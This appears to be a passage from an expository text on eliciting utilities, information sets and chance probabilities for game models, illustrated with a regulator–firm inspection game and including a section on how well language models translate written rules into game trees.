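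The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Jimmy Savage had proposed such a check in 1948, and Moscati gives an example. If $500 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, someone who is indifferent between $600 and a 60 per cent chance of $1,000, with $500 otherwise, has a utility of 0.6 for $600. If she is also indifferent between $1,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $10,000, again with $500 otherwise, then $10,000 has a utility of 1/0.2, or 5. She should therefore be indifferent between $600 and a 12 per cent chance of $10,000, and $500 otherwise, because 0.12 × 5 is 0.6. If she isn't, no set of utilities fits all her answers.

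Later researchers found that people's answers depend on the method used to elicit their utilities. *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) reviewed 28 published utility curves, each divided at a target level of wealth or return. Of the 17 curves from certainty equivalents, 16 showed risk-seeking below the target and 13 showed risk aversion above it. The 11 curves from standard gambles mostly showed the reverse, with 9 risk-averse below the target and 8 risk-seeking above it. The curves came from different studies of different people, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

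The published version, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, reports experiments that demonstrate this effect and four others. The results also depended on the probabilities and sums in the gamble, whether the elicitor combined gains with losses, whether the person was taking on a risk or transferring it, and the wording. A firm might therefore reveal one utility for a fine when asked what would persuade it to accept the risk, and another when asked what it would pay an insurer to take it.

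A 1985 study, *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, used both methods on the same people. Someone who says that €80 for certain is as good as an even chance of €200 (certainty equivalence) should later answer 50 per cent when asked what chance of €200 is as good as €80 for certain (probability equivalence). Wakker and Deneffe cite the study as evidence that the methods give systematically different results. An elicitor can't apply a standard correction, because *Bias in Utility Assessments* found that the size and direction of the bias changed with the gamble and with any starting figure the elicitor suggested.

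Wakker and Deneffe also compared methods within the same people. Participants answered the trade-off questions about life expectancy, then took standard gambles on the same numbers of years. In the other experiment, students and finance researchers answered similar questions about investments.

| Utility by the trade-off method | By the standard gamble, years of life | By the standard gamble, money |
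|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Certainty equivalents came closer to the trade-off results. They differed significantly for years of life but not for money.

Wakker and Deneffe suggest two reasons why the standard gamble gives higher figures, with opposite implications for the regulator. One is that people distort probabilities, especially near certainty. Suppose a firm treats a 2/3 chance of escaping detection as if it were 0.55. The trade-off method would put its utility for complying at 0.55 and imply an inspection rate of 45 per cent. But the firm also distorts its chances when it decides whether to violate, so a rate just above 1/3 is enough to deter it. The standard gamble gives the right rate because it poses the choice the firm faces, between complying for certain and risking detection.

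The other explanation is that people who have to answer with a probability focus too much on probabilities. A firm deciding whether to violate does not have to state a probability. If its utility for complying is 0.50 but it answers 0.70, a regulator who believes the answer will inspect 30 per cent of the time when 50 per cent is necessary, and the firm will violate. The regulator could try to tell these cases apart by offering the firm a series of definite choices instead of asking for a number. Someone advising the firm, however, would want its utilities free of either distortion, and Wakker and Deneffe designed their method for this purpose.

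Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, support measuring utilities by having people compare two gambles rather than a gamble and a sure outcome. They found that expected utility theory described choices well when neither option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40 per cent of participants. They also rejected the theory of distorted probabilities that Wakker and Deneffe had used to explain their own results, so the cause of the certainty effect is still disputed.

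*The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020), a more recent comparison, found even less agreement. Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck four common tests of risk attitude, in random order, and paid them for one of the four. In one test, participants collected boxes from a set of 100, earning 50 cents for each but losing everything if one of their boxes contained a "bomb". In the other three, they chose between a lottery and various certain sums, chose between pairs of lotteries, and picked one lottery from six.

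Any two tests gave compatible estimates of a participant's risk aversion less than half the time. When Holzmeister and Stefan simulated people who drew their choices at random from those made in the experiment, they found a similar amount of disagreement. However, the estimates were related to how risky the participants rated their own choices. The researchers conclude that the participants knew they were taking different risks in different tests, and that it may be wrong to call this inconsistent.

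*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. People's descriptions of their own risk-taking were more stable over time than their choices in behavioural tests, and there was little agreement between measures. An elicitor therefore shouldn't infer a firm's attitude to fines from its general appetite for risk. It is safer to ask about the actual outcomes of the game, using at least two methods, and to go back to the firm if the answers conflict.

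### What a payoff has to include

Sums of money taken from sales figures and a schedule of fines may not represent a player's utilities. The players in Mosteller and Nogee's experiment had a card showing whether each bet was favourable in money terms, but according to Davidson and colleagues, none of them always followed it. Suppose an undetected violation earns a firm €4 million and a detected one costs it €8 million. In money terms, an inspection rate of 1/3 makes the firm indifferent. If losing €8 million would bankrupt the firm, it might want a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection before taking the risk, and the inspection rate that makes it indifferent would fall to 1/10.

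Casualty counts aren't utilities either. If a health official gives every death equal weight, ten certain deaths are as bad as an even chance of twenty or none. An official who especially fears a disaster might accept twelve certain deaths to avoid that gamble, a preference that can't be inferred from expected deaths alone.

A player's payoffs must also include any concern for other people. Suppose the firm's manager dislikes polluting the river as much as losing 1 on the firm's payoff scale. An undetected violation is then worth 3 and a detected one −9, so the inspection rate falls from 1/3 to 1/4. If the dislike is equivalent to losing more than 4, the firm never violates, even without inspections. The manager's answers to a standard gamble about complete outcomes already reflect this dislike, so an analyst who then subtracts it from the payoffs counts it twice.

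To include this concern, the elicitor only has to find out how the manager weighs the river against profit, without comparing the manager's utility with anyone else's. Finding an equilibrium does not require comparing utilities between players either, because each player compares only its own options. But a government that wanted to choose the rule with the greatest total benefit to firms and residents would need to measure their utilities on a common scale, which these methods cannot supply.

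### Experts who answer for an opponent

A firm that knows its answers will set the inspection rate has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose if caught. If it convinces the regulator that the loss would be 20, the rate falls to 4/24, or 1/6, and the firm can expect to gain 2 by violating. Banks and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect opponents in counterterrorism or cybersecurity to reveal their preferences. They add that analysts often ignore uncertainty about those preferences, although a game's solution may be sensitive to them.

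One alternative is to ask experts to answer for the opponent, starting with what the opponent wants. In 2010, Gregory Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt arranged al-Qaeda's objectives in a hierarchy, separating the aims it pursued for their own sake from those that were means to other aims. Such a hierarchy shows which outcomes the analyst has to distinguish. For example, a regulator who considers only a company's profits may learn from former managers that its directors mainly fear prosecution. The hierarchy does not show how much of one aim the opponent would give up for another.

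In 2009, Heather Rosoff and Richard John described "decision analysis by proxy", which estimates a terrorist leader's utilities by having an expert answer a multi-attribute assessment as the leader would. Because the expert is unsure of the leader's priorities, the analyst varies the weights on the attributes and calculates how often each attack ranks first. The analyst can then use the resulting probabilities directly in an adversarial risk analysis.

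Experts on terrorism may know little about utility theory, and Chen Wang and Vicki Bier reduced what they have to do. In their 2013 method, each expert only ranks targets by how attractive they are to the opponent, and the analyst works out which weights would produce that ranking. Suppose the opponent cares about casualties, with weight w, and publicity, with weight 1 − w, and three targets have these scores:

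| Target | Casualties | Publicity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An expert ranks B first, A second and C last. B beats A only if 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) is greater than 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), so w must be below 0.625. A beats C only if w is above 0.5, so this ranking narrows w to between 0.5 and 0.625. If another expert also ranks B first but puts C ahead of A, their w is between 1/3 and 1/2. With more experts, the analyst can build a probability distribution for w that shows how much they disagree.

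The rankings don't measure how the attacker compares an attack with staying away. That comparison determined how much coverage the police needed in the airport example. Someone would still have to ask the experts to compare staying away with a gamble between success and capture. The scores also have to cover everything the attacker cares about, and nobody has the attackers' own answers to check them against.

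### Losses collected as distributions

Some analysts avoid eliciting the opponent's utilities by assuming that its gain is the defender's loss. Rass (2017), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)*, uses this assumption for computer security, so experts need to assess only the defender's losses. In an online survey, they choose one of six categories of loss for each combination of defence and attack, and leave blank anything they know nothing about. They answer separately and anonymously, which stops them from deferring to their superiors. Rass uses the probability distribution of all the answers as the payoff, so the experts do not have to agree on one number.

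The categories allow experts to compare different kinds of harm. In Rass's example, the most serious category covers a loss of over €1 million in intellectual property, possible bankruptcy, or irreversible harm to a customer. Whoever writes the table has already decided that these are equally bad, so the experts never make that judgement about utility. The distributions also combine disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. If half the experts are sure that a loss will be small and the other half are sure that it will be large, the result looks the same as if every expert thought the two equally likely. An analyst might resolve the disagreement by asking the experts for their reasons, but may have to accept the risk if every expert is uncertain.

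Rass acknowledges that assuming directly opposed interests may be unrealistic, but defends it as a worst case, since the real result can only be better for the defender. Under this assumption, the firm in the inspection game violates simply to hurt the regulator. The regulator then does best to inspect every time, which guarantees it at least −6. The real firm would comply if it were always inspected, giving the regulator −1. That is better than −6, as Rass argues, but the regulator could get about −1/3 by committing to an inspection rate just above 1/3. This supports Banks and colleagues' complaint that game theory often recommends expensive protection against opponents who are less ruthless than it assumes.

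### Payoffs inferred from play

An analyst with a record of past play can try to infer the payoffs from it, an approach computer scientists call inverse game theory. Suppose the analyst sees 30 inspections and 18 violations in 90 rounds of the inspection game and assumes that both sides are playing the equilibrium. The inspection rate of 1/3 implies that the firm's utility for complying is 2/3, and the violation rate of 1/5 implies that the regulator gains four times as much from inspecting a violator as it loses from inspecting a compliant firm.

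With only ninety rounds, the usual 95 per cent margin of error puts the inspection rate between about 0.24 and 0.43. If the firm gains 4 from an undetected violation, its loss when caught could be anywhere from about 5 to 13. Even a perfect record would give only one payoff ratio for each player, which is not enough to recommend a binding rate.

The regulator learns nothing about the firm from this calculation, because the regulator itself chooses the inspection rate that reveals the firm's payoffs. It has to vary the rate and watch how the firm responds. If the firm violates when the regulator publishes a binding rate of 0.3 but complies at 0.4, the rate at which it is indifferent lies between the two, and its loss when caught is between 6 and about 9.3. If the firm complies at every rate the regulator tries, the regulator learns only an upper limit on that indifference rate.

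Real firms do not switch so neatly between choices. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a model of games in which players make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In its usual form, the logarithm of the odds of a violation is proportional to the difference in expected payoff between violating and complying. Suppose the firm violates 83 per cent of the time at a published inspection rate of 0.2 and 31 per cent of the time at 0.4. The log odds are about 1.6 and −0.8, and a straight line between them reaches zero at a rate of 1/3. The regulator can therefore find the rate at which the firm is indifferent, even though its choices are erratic. But it can't tell whether the firm cares a great deal about the payoffs and is prone to mistakes, or cares little and is less prone to them, because both would produce the same record.

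A firm that realises the regulator is experimenting can mislead it. If the firm complies while the regulator tests a rate of 0.2, it gives up an expected gain of 1.6 in each trial round but makes the regulator believe that 0.2 is enough to deter violations. If the regulator then adopts that rate, the firm can violate and gain an expected 1.6 a round until the regulator notices.

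## Can information sets be established from interviews and descriptions?

The analyst could infer the regulator's payoffs from the violation rate of 1/5 only by assuming that neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. To establish this, an elicitor has to ask, for each choice in the game, when the player makes it, what the player will have seen by then, what it will remember of earlier events and its own earlier choices, and whether the other players know all this.

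The order of events by the clock is not enough. A firm that dumps its waste on Monday moves before an inspector who calls on Tuesday. But if the regulator can't learn what happened on Monday before it decides on the visit, the game is the same as if both sides had chosen at once. Three different sets of answers lead to three of the earlier versions of the inspection game:

| What the elicitor learns | Information sets | Violations | Regulator's expected payoff |
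|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can't see violations before it decides, and the firm can't see inspectors coming | The regulator's two choice points are in one set | 1/5 of the time | −2 |
| A sensor shows the regulator every violation before it decides | Each of the regulator's two points is a set of its own | None | 0 |
| The regulator publishes a binding rate just above 1/3, and the firm can't see individual visits coming | For each possible rate, the firm has one set with two points, inspector coming or not | None | about −1/3 |

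The third game assumes that the firm observes the inspection rate but not the individual visits. Suppose a friend at the regulator's office phones the firm whenever an inspector sets out. The firm then complies on those days and violates on all others, and the regulator's expected payoff falls to about −7. A regulator who knew about the calls would do better by inspecting every time, which yields −1. "The firm knows our inspection policy" is too vague an answer because it could describe either a firm that has read the published rate or one that gets the calls. The regulator's staff may also describe the procedure in the manual, while former employees of the firm know what actually happens.

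### Checks on the answers

An elicitor can find some mistakes without knowing anything about the subject. One check is whether every point in an information set offers the same actions, as the definition in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) requires. Suppose a plant manager says she can't tell whether an inspector is on the site, but lists "show the inspector only the clean half of the plant" among her options when one is. Having that option would tell her that an inspector was there. Either she can tell after all, or she makes that choice later, after the inspector has introduced himself.

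A second check is that information sets can't overlap. An inspector who judges pollution by eye may be unable to tell a low level from a medium one, or a medium level from a high one, but can tell low from high. No grouping of the three levels into separate information sets fits those answers. The analyst can instead add a chance move for how the water looks, so that the inspector knows its appearance but not the true level.

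The third check is perfect recall, a condition that Harold Kuhn studied in the early 1950s. A player with perfect recall never forgets what it once knew or did. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) gives a version that an analyst can apply mechanically. For each point where a player chooses, the analyst lists the information sets the player has already passed through and the action it took at each. Any two points in the same information set must have identical lists.

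Suppose a regulator's spring team decides whether to inspect a firm, and its autumn team decides again. If the autumn team doesn't know whether the spring team inspected, the points "inspected in spring" and "did not inspect in spring" are in one information set. The regulator's own past actions differ between these points, so it lacks perfect recall. One person would rarely forget whether they had inspected, but the autumn team could easily not know if the two teams don't share files.

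Perfect recall matters because a player can randomise in two ways: by picking a complete plan at random before the game starts (a mixed strategy), or by randomising separately at each information set (a behaviour strategy). Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper state it, is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point in the tree with the same probability.

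For example, the regulator may want to visit exactly once a year, with an even chance of spring or autumn. If the autumn team knows what happened in spring, the spring team can flip a coin and the autumn team can go only if the spring team didn't. If the autumn team doesn't know and each team flips its own coin, the firm gets two visits a quarter of the time and none a quarter of the time. No other pair of independent visit probabilities achieves the plan either. Head office could still carry it out by flipping one coin in January and sending both teams their instructions. The elicitor therefore has to ask whether the teams share records and whether anyone coordinates them. If neither is the case, the analyst can treat the teams as two players with the same payoffs.

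Asking only what a player can see at the moment of choosing can easily produce information sets that violate perfect recall. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had this problem with Leduc poker, a small version of poker with two rounds of betting. In the second round, the program did not show a player all of the first-round betting, so different histories looked the same. The method for computing an equilibrium is guaranteed to work only with perfect recall, so Aguilar Martín had to add the full record of public bets before using it.

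### What each side knows about the other's information

Analysis of a game tree normally assumes that every player knows the whole tree, including who can see what. The sensor in the second game deters the firm only if the firm knows about it. A firm that has never heard of the sensor may keep violating a fifth of the time. The regulator then inspects after every violation and at no other time, for an expected payoff of 1/5 × (−6), or −1.2. That is better than the −2 it would get without a sensor, but telling the firm about the sensor would raise the regulator's payoff to 0.

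A standard tree also has no place for some of this information. Battigalli and Bonanno point out that the language of extensive-form games isn't rich enough to settle whether every player knows that play has reached a particular part of the tree. In the game with the sensor, for instance, the tree records what the regulator knows when it decides on a visit, but not whether the firm, which has already moved, learns that an inspector is coming. What the firm learns can affect the equilibrium only if the firm has another choice to make, such as whether to clean up before the inspector arrives. If it does, the elicitor must add that choice to the tree and ask what the firm will know when making it.

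If the regulator isn't sure what the firm can see, the game has incomplete information. The analyst then needs types, such as the warned and unwarned firms described earlier, and a probability for each. Drawing the information sets more carefully won't help. Suppose the regulator can't commit to an inspection rate, and both sides know there is a probability r that the firm gets a warning before each visit. A warned firm violates whenever no inspector is coming, so the regulator loses at least 10r by not inspecting, compared with 1 by visiting a compliant firm.

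If r is above 1/10, the regulator should inspect every time, even if unwarned firms never violate. Below 1/10, it inspects a third of the time, as before, and an unwarned firm violates with probability (1 − 10r)/(5(1 − r)). When r is 0.05, this probability is about 0.11 and the regulator's expected payoff is −1.5. That is better than the −2 it gets when no leak is possible, because the possibility of a leak makes the regulator more willing to inspect and unwarned firms violate less. If a regulator says only that a leak is "unlikely", the elicitor can't tell whether it should inspect a third of the time or every time.

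### Diagrams for several decision makers

Asking about every pair of points in a large tree is impractical, since a player with 20 choice points has 190 pairs to consider. An influence diagram reduces the work by showing each decision or uncertain event once, however many times it would appear in a tree. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extends these diagrams from one decision maker to several. Rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for chance events and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow from a chance event or decision to another decision means that the player making the second decision will know the outcome of the first when choosing.

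In their example, Alice wants a patio with a view of the ocean, but a tree belonging to her neighbour Bob blocks it. She considers poisoning the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is sick and can pay a tree doctor to treat it. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how healthy the tree is. An elicitor can find out who knows what by asking about each possible arrow in turn, such as whether Bob will know if the tree is sick when he decides whether to call the doctor. He will, so the diagram has an arrow from the tree's health to that decision. It has no arrow there from Alice's decision to poison the tree, because Bob can't observe it.

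The arrows into a decision determine its information sets. Two points for the same decision are in the same set exactly when everything with an arrow into that decision has the same value at both. Alice's choice about the patio appears at eight points in the game tree, depending on whether she used poison, whether the tree is sick and whether the doctor came. She knows about the poison and the doctor, so the eight points form four sets of two. The arrow from the poisoning to the patio comes from what *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) calls the no-forgetting assumption, under which players know their earlier decisions when they make later ones. This assumption builds in perfect recall, so the elicitor still has to ask whether the player really has it.

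A diagram can also show which questions to leave out. Poison affects the tree's survival only by making it sick, and Bob can see whether it is sick. Koller and Milch conclude that Bob can decide whether to call the doctor without knowing Alice's strategy for using poison. An adviser to Bob therefore doesn't need to ask how tempted she is to use it, but an adviser to Alice has to predict whether Bob will call the doctor. *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* (2017) describes a related simplification, in which the analyst removes information that a player has but doesn't need for a particular decision.

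A diagram can be much smaller than the tree. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, landowners along a new road decide in turn what to build, and each sees only the two plots immediately to the north and some private information about their own land. With ten owners, two kinds of land and two kinds of building, the tree has 2²⁰ ends, or about a million. The diagram has ten decisions with at most three arrows into each. But if some moves end the game at once and others lead to long sequences of choices, a straightforward diagram can be much larger than the tree.

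The diagram of the inspection game has one rectangle for the firm's decision and one for the regulator's. If no arrow connects them, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. An arrow from the firm's decision to the regulator's means that a perfect sensor shows the regulator what the firm chose. If the elicitor's notes require arrows in both directions, they contain a mistake, because the two sides can't both wait to see the other's choice before deciding.

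A less reliable sensor appears as an oval between the rectangles. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) argues that information is much easier to analyse when described by conditional probabilities, as in these diagrams, than when a tree is divided into information sets. Suppose the sensor gives an alarm after 90 per cent of violations and on 10 per cent of days without a violation. The regulator never inspects without an alarm and inspects after 10/27 of alarms, which gives a violator the usual 1/3 chance of being inspected. The firm violates only 1/37 of the time, because at that rate an alarm means a 1/5 chance of a violation. The regulator's expected payoff is about −0.27, so even this imperfect sensor removes most of the loss of 2. An elicitor who recorded only that the regulator "can't be sure" what the firm has done would miss the sensor's effect.

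### Language models and written rules

Rulebooks and procedure manuals sometimes contain the answers to these questions. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, tested whether language models could turn written descriptions into complete game trees. They wrote descriptions of 18 games, 11 of which had imperfect information, and adapted many of them from classic games so that the models could not simply recall the answers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

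In their method, GameInterpreter, the model first uses the description and three worked examples to write only the code that groups points into information sets, along with its reasoning. It then uses that code to write the whole tree for Gambit, a program that computes equilibria. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again. The researchers had the model attempt each game five times and checked the results by hand.

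| GPT-4o, games translated correctly | Without the first stage | With the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, at least once in five attempts | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Imperfect information, at least once in five attempts | 2 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Imperfect information, all five times | 1 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

Asking about information separately therefore helped a great deal, but an analyst who ran the full method once could not rely on the result. The size of the game doesn't explain the remaining errors. GPT-4o was right all five times on a three-player game with 22 decision points, but only two of five times on a nuclear crisis game with five decision points. The method translated all 112 descriptions from another set correctly within two attempts, but nearly all of those were two-by-two games with simultaneous moves.

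Newer models do better, though hidden information remains the harder part. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for ten games from the rules and a few sample plays, correcting them after failed tests. It produced correct programs for all five games with perfect information. For the other five, it also had to write code to infer what might have happened from what one player had seen. On new plays, this code was right at least 93 per cent of the time in four games but only 54 per cent of the time in gin rummy. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a single attempt at similar tasks. Its code passed 98 per cent of basic checks but only 14 per cent of those on hidden information.

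Aguilar Martín tested the more recent GPT-5.4 on a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player can ever see the centre square. When the description included this rule, the model's program showed each player the right information every time. When Aguilar Martín left the rule out, the program showed the right information 2 per cent of the time. The instructions required the model to say what each player saw, so it had to guess, and the error couldn't be detected from the program's handling of the moves, which was still entirely correct. An analyst who gives a model interview notes can't count on it to notice that the interviewer forgot to ask who sees what.

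Trying out a few typical cases may not reveal such a mistake either. Aguilar Martín also built a game in which a program misjudged the opponent's private information only in the last round. The program passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 games of random play because random players almost never reached that round. It lost every game against a competent opponent. Replacing one of the random games with a competently played one exposed the error. In an interview, the elicitor should ask what each side would see in the situations a capable opponent would try to create, even if those situations have never happened.

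Records of past moves cannot replace interviews because, as Aguilar Martín notes, a complete list of positions and moves is compatible with any account of what the players could see. An analyst who assumes that the players choose sensibly can sometimes infer what they could see. For example, if inspections follow violations much more often than chance would explain, the regulator can probably see the violations. But if the firm knows that the regulator has a perfect sensor, the firm never violates and the regulator never inspects, so the record contains no evidence that the sensor exists.

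## Can experts supply the chance probabilities?

Once an elicitor knows what each side can see, they may still need probabilities for chance moves in the game tree. An expert can judge these like any other fact, without first working out what the players expect of one another, because a chance event such as a snowfall or an instrument fault does not respond to anyone's strategy. By contrast, a firm deciding whether to violate may change its mind when it learns how often the regulator inspects. The probabilities of types and of other players' choices are harder to judge, and the next two sections cover them.

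Chance is not always easy to distinguish from a player's choice. If inspectors sometimes miss dumped waste because snow has covered it, the miss is a chance event, but it is partly the firm's doing if the firm buries its waste whenever it expects a visit. In the second case, the analyst should add burying as an action and ask for two detection probabilities, one for buried waste and one for waste in the open.

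### An inspection that can miss a violation

Most versions of the inspection game so far have assumed that a visit always detects a violation, although one used a detection probability of 0.8. Here the detection probability is a variable, d, and a missed violation gives the firm 4 and the regulator −11, as in that version.

If the regulator inspects with probability y, a firm that violates is caught with probability dy. It expects

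−8dy + 4(1 − dy) = 4 − 12dy,

and it gets 0 by complying, so it is indifferent when y = 1/(3d). If the firm violates with probability x, the regulator expects

−(1 − x) + x[−6d − 11(1 − d)] = −1 − 10x + 5dx

from inspecting and −10x from not inspecting. These are equal when x = 1/(5d).

When d is below 1/3, the firm expects a positive payoff of 4 − 12d even if an inspector comes every time. No inspection rate deters it, so a regulator who wants compliance needs better instruments or a heavier penalty.

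| Detection probability (d) | Regulator inspects | Firm violates | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 of the time | 1/5 of the time | −2 |
| 0.8 | 5/12 of the time | 1/4 of the time | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 of the time | 2/5 of the time | −4 |
| 0.4 | 5/6 of the time | 1/2 of the time | −5 |
| 0.3 | Always | Always | −9.5 |
| 0.1 | Never | Always | −10 |

Both sides' expected payoffs are linear in d, so if neither side knows d exactly and they hold the same opinion of it, both can use its mean, as with the untried sensor in the discussion of Harsanyi's types. If the firm knows how good the inspectors are and the regulator does not, the regulator needs the whole distribution of d, not just its mean, and the firm's knowledge becomes part of its type.

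### Asking one expert

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, advise analysts to use expert judgement only where data are insufficient and more would be hard to get. A regulator could measure d by staging violations at cooperative plants and counting how many its inspectors find. Its ordinary records can't be used to estimate d because they omit the violations that inspectors missed. Inspectors get no feedback on those violations either, so long experience may not have taught them their detection rate.

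If staging violations is impractical, the simplest method is to ask an expert directly. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking about frequencies where possible, for example "Out of 100 visits to firms that were dumping waste, how many would find it?" They also recommend asking for percentiles of the expert's distribution instead of a single number. An expert who gives 60, 80 and 92 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles thinks that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 80 and that it has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 60 and 92.

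Some chance events happen only once, such as a court ruling on whether this year's penalties are legal. A range around the probability of a single event has no clear meaning in standard probability theory. Hanea and colleagues would still ask the expert for a range, because it may prompt her to think of reasons her best estimate could be wrong. They would put only the best estimate into the model. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this benefit enough.

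A probability wheel lets an expert express a probability without stating a number. It is a disc with a pointer and two sectors, blue and red, whose sizes the elicitor can adjust. The expert chooses between winning a prize if inspectors find the next staged violation and winning the same prize if the pointer lands on blue. The elicitor adjusts the blue sector until the expert has no preference. The blue share of the disc is then her probability that inspectors will find the violation. Both bets offer the same prize, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice. The wheel works badly for rare events because people can't easily compare very thin sectors.

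*Probability elicitation for belief networks* (Renooij, 2001) reports that experts prefer marking a scale to writing down numbers, because numbers suggest more accuracy than they feel they can offer. The paper also reviews the mental shortcuts that distort their answers. People judge an event to be likely if examples come easily to mind, and an inspector probably remembers the violations he found better than he can imagine the ones he missed. People also start from an initial figure and adjust it too little, so an elicitor who mentions last year's estimate of 80 per cent will probably get an answer close to it.

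Another error is to neglect how common something is to begin with. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read an uninformative description of a man from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Their median estimate of the chance that he was an engineer was 50 per cent, but it should have been 30 per cent. The imperfect sensor from the previous section gave an alarm after 90 per cent of violations, but violations were so rare in equilibrium that an alarm meant only a 1/5 chance of a violation. An elicitor should ask how often the sensor gives an alarm after a violation, which is a fact about the sensor. The chance that an alarm means a violation also depends on the firm's strategy, and the analyst can calculate it from the equilibrium.

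Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Inspectors could overstate d to look competent, or understate it to justify more visits, since the inspection rate is 1/(3d). Renooij suggests telling experts that the elicitor wants an honest assessment, not a promise, and preparing questions about both an event and its opposite. For example, an expert who says inspectors find 80 per cent of violations and miss 30 per cent has to reconsider at least one figure, because the two must add up to 100 per cent.

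### Paying for honest answers

If the event will eventually be observable, as with a staged violation, the analyst can pay the expert according to her accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a person who maximises her expected score does best by reporting her true probability. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score. An expert who reports r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. If her true probability is p, her expected penalty is

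p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on r, and (r − p)² is smallest when r = p, so honesty is best.

The proof assumes that the expert cares only about her expected score. Suppose the analyst pays €100 minus 100 times the penalty, and the expert thinks detection has a probability of 0.8. An honest report pays €96 if the inspectors find the violation and €36 if they don't. A report of 0.74 pays about €93 or €45, which narrows the gap but slightly lowers the average payment. If the expert's utility is the square root of the payment, she does best by reporting about 0.74. Risk aversion thus pulls reports towards 1/2, and a regulator who treated 0.74 as her true belief would set its inspection rate at 45 per cent instead of 42.

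Schlag and Tremewan (2020) analyse a method in *Simple Belief Elicitation* that avoids the distortion if the event can happen many times. The expert guesses how many of n independent trials will succeed and wins a fixed prize only if she is exactly right. She therefore maximises her chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. If she guesses b, her probability must lie between b/(n + 1) and (b + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if she guesses that inspectors will find 16 of 20 staged violations, d lies between 0.76 and 0.81.

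They compared this with Edi Karni's method, which also removes the effect of risk aversion but takes more explaining. Under Karni's method, a person states a probability, and a computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1. When the number is below her stated probability, she wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise she wins it with a probability equal to the number drawn. In an experiment with 168 people, the first belief question was about other people's choices. Those using Karni's method took an average of 162 seconds to read the instructions and answer it, compared with 56 seconds for those using the guessing method. In a later task about drawing balls from an urn, the correct answer was 82 per cent, but 33 per cent of Karni's group answered exactly 50 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the guessing group. On the first question, people with lower scores on a short reasoning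 test were more likely to answer 50 per cent under Karni's method, which suggests that some of these answers reflected confusion and that a rule that is proper in theory can still produce poor data if people don't understand it.

### Bringing several experts together

An analyst who consults several experts has to decide whether they should talk to one another and how to arrive at one answer. Hanea and colleagues compare three protocols: SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") and Roger Cooke's classical model. A fourth, the Delphi method, dates from work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s.

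| Protocol | What experts learn about each other's views | How the final answer emerges |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries of estimates and reasons | Experts revise over several rounds until their answers settle |
| SHELF | Discussion after private estimates | The group agrees on one distribution |
| IDEA | Discussion after private estimates | The analyst combines a second set of private estimates |
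| Classical model | Nothing about the others' estimates | The analyst weights the experts by their answers to test questions |

In all four protocols, experts begin with private estimates, which stops a dominant colleague from setting everyone's starting point. Discussion can reveal that two experts understand the question differently. One inspector might take "detects a violation" to mean noticing the smell, while another takes it to mean collecting evidence that would stand up in court. Discussion also makes the experts' errors less independent, and Hanea and colleagues found little evidence on whether the benefits outweigh this drawback. In some IDEA exercises, experts stayed close to their first answers unless they heard a good reason to change them, and discussion usually improved the group's estimate. The first study to check a SHELF panel's accuracy had only three experts. Nobody has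 compared the protocols in an experiment large enough to choose between them.

The usual advice is to recruit four to ten experts. Reputation is a poor guide to choosing them, since research has found no correlation between people's credentials or colleagues' recommendations and the quality of their judgements about uncertain facts.

The time and number of experts required also limit the choice of method. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. A risk assessment for five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over a number of years. A regulator who needs to estimate one detection probability may reasonably settle for a day with five experts.

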